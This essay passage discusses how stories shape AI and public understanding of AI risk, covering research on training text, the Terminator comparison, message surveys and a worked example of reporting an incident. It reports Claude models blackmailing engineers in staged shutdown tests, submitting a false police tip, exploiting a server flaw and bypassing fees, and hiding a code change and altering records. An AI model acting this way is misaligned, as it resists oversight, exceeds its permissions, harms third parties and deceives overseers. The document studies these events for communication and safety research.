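If Hermann is right, it makes little sense to criticise *The Terminator* for getting the technology wrong. The mistake is to use the film as evidence, whether to argue that AI will attack people or that the risk is imaginary because it resembles a film. Audiences may take a metaphor literally, although the students interviewed in Budapest mostly did not. Hermann's point doesn't apply to advertisements or news reports, which make claims about real technology.

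### Stories as training text

The project considered how stories affect AI through people, such as voters, ministers and researchers. Stories can now also affect AI more directly, through the text used to train language models. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from a very large body of text that includes science fiction and arguments about whether AI will kill everyone.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took up this subject after a test in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, rather than training that had accidentally encouraged the behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training used ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model acted on its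 own with software tools. They hypothesised that the model took the unfamiliar prompt for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. They wrote that it had "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits the idea that it was playing a part.

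To change the expectations, they then trained a model on new stories about AIs that behave well. The model misbehaved significantly less, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. They also trained on a larger collection that combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

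The result shows that training text can change how a model acts in situations the text never mentions. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stories, because the larger collection also contained the constitutional documents. It also doesn't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because training can correct a behavior without reversing its original cause. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user on an ethical dilemma also worked very well, and those were not stories about AI.

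In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly by training models from scratch on different text. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one. The artificial documents covered situations similar to some of these scenarios but not others.

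| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered (%) | Misaligned choices, situations not covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The benefit of the positive documents extended to new situations and largely remained after the kind of further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The harm from the negative documents was small and did not extend to new situations. After the further training, the model trained on the negative documents even made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained only on ordinary text.

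Removing discussion of AI made a clear difference, so ordinary writing about AI contributed to misaligned choices in these models. It can't have been the only cause, since the model without it still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the covered situations. The models were also choosing between two written options, which is much easier to measure than what a model does when it can act. The filter removed passages about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, along with news and technical research on how AI systems might deceive their developers, so the result doesn't separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing. Papers by AI safety researchers may have contributed as much to the misaligned choices as films did.

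## What people who explain AI risk can take from the project

The Royal Society team wrote mainly for people who talk about AI in their work, and it looked for advice in the disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and climate change. Participants' accounts at the second workshop are personal recollections, so they are limited as evidence, but they contain some of the project's most practical material. One of them also fits poorly with the project's main argument.

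### Lessons from nuclear power, GM crops and climate change

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", and decades later people were still quoting him as an example of an inflated claim. The technology did advance, but more slowly than believers in the hype expected, which affected later policy and investment. The Royal Society team suggested that the main parties agree on a range of credible scenarios and use those in public. People who disagree about dates can still agree on a range, though for AI it would have to be very wide because informed forecasts differ by decades.

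Nuclear power also frightened people, because of the mushroom clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the invisibility of radiation, and later the accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Some participants thought the fear had partly helped, because it encouraged researchers and engineers to make safety part of their culture. The team accepted that extreme fear can be useful in this way, but warned elsewhere that false fears waste attention and lead to bad regulation. These positions are compatible only if people can tell false fears from justified ones. Fear improved nuclear safety because reactors really could release radiation, so a story's melodrama is a poor guide to whether it will do harm.

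Supporters of GM crops promised rice enriched with vitamin A and plants that could survive drought, but much of the public wanted to know who was developing the crops and who would profit. The team concluded that communicators should find out which wider concerns people have attached to a technology, because these can draw debate away from its actual risks and benefits. With AI, the wider concerns are harder to separate from the risks, because a few companies build the most capable systems and their decisions about safety are part of the risk. Asking who makes money from AI is therefore a relevant response to a talk on misalignment.

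Climate scientists had trouble communicating because terms such as "low confidence" and "unlikely" mean different things to different groups. A scientist who has low confidence in a forecast may mean that the evidence is thin, while a listener may think the forecast is probably wrong. Effects that were decades away also left people feeling powerless or uninterested. The team recommended clear models that show the uncertainties, the alternative futures and what different interventions would change. Statements such as "there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone" fall well short of this. The number is somebody's judgement, not a measured frequency, and it means little unless the speaker explains what they assume governments and companies will do in the meantime.

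### The advice to communicators

The team considered control of public narratives "neither achievable nor desirable", so it advised adding better stories. It asked communicators to work out how confident they can be about each part of a topic, and to make clear the limits of informed speculation. It also asked how they could create excitement without hype, but didn't offer an answer.

The team suggested replacing the humanoid robot with pictures and analogies drawn from other kinds of intelligence, such as bees, ants and octopuses. It also mentioned businesses and other human organisations, though it thought the public might find them less compelling. A business is probably the best of these analogies for explaining risk, because it has no single body, can pursue a target that few of its employees care about, and can do great harm without malice.

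Communicators can also connect AI to everyday life. The Royal Society (2017) had already pointed to systems that help doctors detect breast cancer and emergency services respond to floods. These examples are good corrections to the image of AI as a robot, but both show benefits, and people who explain risk need equally ordinary examples of failure.

The team also wanted more varied voices and named two networks that already supported them, Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. It recommended media training for scientists and money for public engagement within large research grants. It also wanted real dialogue with the public, such as the citizens' juries on automated decisions run by the RSA, a British charity. People at events like these tend to ask what an application is for, who benefits and why anyone needs it. DeepMind, an AI developer, supported both the juries and the Royal Society's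 lecture series on AI. After the experience with GM crops, organisers would be wise to disclose such support before the audience discovers it.

Finally, the team accepted that communicators could use famous stories to introduce the subject. A researcher could begin with a well-known film, show what is implausible about it, and then explain what AI can actually do. This works less well when part of the film is plausible, and people who worry about existential risk disagree about whether any of *The Terminator* is.

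### Whether AI risk is like *The Terminator*

Several prominent people who take the risk seriously reject the comparison to the Terminator. Asked about *Terminator 2* on a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper replied, "I don't think AI risk looks much like Terminator". Piper thought that stories about robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on the problem by making it sound ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained in 2018 about journalists who put the Terminator on every article. Yudkowsky said nobody sensible expected computers to spontaneously develop a desire to hurt people. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Hilden that people imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real systems have no malevolence.

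The pseudonymous writer skluug argues in an Effective Altruism Forum essay that these critics have misremembered the films. In the first, Skynet decides to exterminate humanity because it sees all people as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Neither motive involves hatred. Skynet's reasoning is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals have the same reasons to gain power and keep running, since a system can't achieve much once it's turned off. Critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

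skluug argues that the case for concern needs only two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. *The Terminator* contains both, so telling an audience that the risk is nothing like the film is misleading. It may also backfire, because a speaker who rejects the comparison and then describes machines exterminating humanity will seem confused or evasive. skluug doesn't accuse people who reject the comparison of deliberate deception, but suspects that fear of ridicule has influenced their reasoning.

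skluug also thinks campaigners are wasting an advantage. The philosopher Toby Ord has said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, along with news of a comet hitting Jupiter, helped win political support for work on asteroids. Ord was not optimistic about repeating that success with other catastrophic risks, as skluug acknowledges.

The disagreement is easier to settle if one considers the image and the plot of The Terminator separately. Most of the objections to the image are valid. A reader who sees a glaring metal humanoid with a gun above a news story doesn't see Skynet's reasons, so the image does suggest malice. It also directs attention to robots and away from language models.

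The objection about malice doesn't fit the plot, at least as the first two films explain it. Other objections are stronger. The time travel is unnecessary, as skluug agrees, and the war is far too even. Skynet never does anything especially clever, perhaps because there would be no film if people had no chance. skluug replies that this makes the real risk "worse than Terminator", which is fair if one expects AI to become vastly more intelligent than people. Some researchers also expect a catastrophe to develop in ways that don't involve a single system suddenly becoming dangerous.

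skluug overlooks one difference. Skynet becomes self-aware shortly before it fights back, which suggests that consciousness is what makes a machine dangerous. The argument about instrumental convergence doesn't depend on consciousness at all. A viewer who learned about the risk from the film might feel safe with any system that plainly had no inner life.

Resistance to shutdown has also appeared outside fiction. The best-known evidence so far comes from staged blackmail tests. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the same evaluation without blackmailing anyone. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of other misbehaviour, in which models altered records, hid a change to computer code and mislabelled a transcript.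 Pictures of armed robots would not prepare anyone to look for these behaviours.

So a good answer to "Is it like *The Terminator*?" would be "partly". A powerful system that resists when people try to shut it down is close to the real concern. Robot soldiers and time travel aren't part of that concern, and the system wouldn't have to hate anyone or be conscious. Researchers could easily test whether this answer leaves an audience better informed than a flat "no".

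### What tests of messages have measured

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI people find most compelling, surveying 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

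Messaging about jobs did best and messaging about children came second, with little difference between the three messages on that theme. Existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should talk about harms close to people's lives, which supports the Royal Society team's advice about everyday life.

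People had to choose between messages, so the result is a ranking. A message that finishes last may still move people, only less than the others do. Wording also mattered in some cases. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Nobody in the survey had to sign a petition or contact a politician, so the most compelling theme may not be the one that gets the most people to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

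Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy and communication. They said existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers they have never experienced, but their survey didn't test these explanations. They suggested that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention, but that most would then dismiss it.

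Four months later, an audience at Harvard heard almost exactly that message. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then asked him questions and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience had its turn. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys.

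The question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which exaggerates the change. The average rose by only about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. Newcomers moved most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised them.

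The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their starting estimates were already high compared with the 5% median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked a similar question without the words about unimpeded companies. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. The result shows that the message can persuade some people who come to listen, but it provides little evidence about everyone else, so it doesn't contradict the earlier survey.

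The studies also used different measures of success. Kestin and Soares measured whether listeners moved towards the speaker's view. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would mobilise people, and used people's preferences among messages as a proxy for action. The Royal Society team wanted a well-informed debate, in which people's beliefs become more accurate and their confidence matches the evidence.

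A communicator can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Campaigning on jobs might win a large retraining programme that does nothing about misalignment. A clear, balanced talk might calm frightened listeners without leading any of them to join a protest. At Harvard, the newcomers' confidence in their own estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. Kestin and Soares took the general rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity, but on a question that divides experts it could equally be overconfidence. Checking whether people had learned anything would require asking them questions with known answers, such as what a model did in a particular test, and perhaps asking them to explain the best argument against the speaker.

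### An illustration: three ways to open the same story

The following openings are invented, but the events are real. They come from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes things that Claude models did on real websites and servers without anyone intending it. Suppose a writer begins like this:

> AI has gone rogue. Anthropic's Claude has lied to detectives hunting a killer and hacked into government computers. What will it do when we try to switch it off?

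Claude did submit an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, but no detective received it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The hacking claim runs separate cases together. In one, Claude exploited a software flaw on a university's server, and in another it queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. The question about switching it off has nothing to do with any of these cases. A sceptical writer might go wrong in the other direction:

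> Relax, this isn't *The Terminator*. A chatbot filled in a web form during a routine test, and the message went to spam. It was only following instructions.

This leaves out everything except the tip. It also makes too much of the instructions. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains, Anthropic had banned several kinds of action, such as logging in or making purchases, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Nobody told the model to pose as a witness. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the website didn't give one. A better opening might be:

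> In July, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up tasks on random web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam and never reached a detective, but Anthropic didn't tell the police until October, a delay they called "unacceptable". Claude models have also worked around restrictions on other websites. Anthropic says the impact was minimal, but it hasn't said how often this happens, so nobody outside the company can judge.

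The last three sentences follow the advice about confidence by separating what happened from Anthropic's assessment of it and then stating what is unknown. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs in which they occurred. The writer should also not use a good result on another test as reassurance, because Haiku 4.5 is one of the models that passed the blackmail evaluation.

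The web form connects the story to everyday life, and a screenshot of it would be a more accurate illustration than a robot. Naming Anthropic and describing the task it set follows the lesson from GM crops, since readers will want to know who was responsible. Quoting the police modestly widens the range of voices beyond the developer. The advice on dialogue is harder to follow in an opening paragraph, because it would require the writer to answer readers' questions afterwards, or Anthropic to face the Philadelphia police and residents in public.

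The better version is also longer and less exciting. It would have to compete with headlines such as Landymore's (2026) *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, published on the day of Anthropic's announcement. "Furious" is a strong reading of a formal police statement, but the rest of the headline is accurate. A writer could be as direct, put the false tip in the first sentence and still have room to mention the spam.
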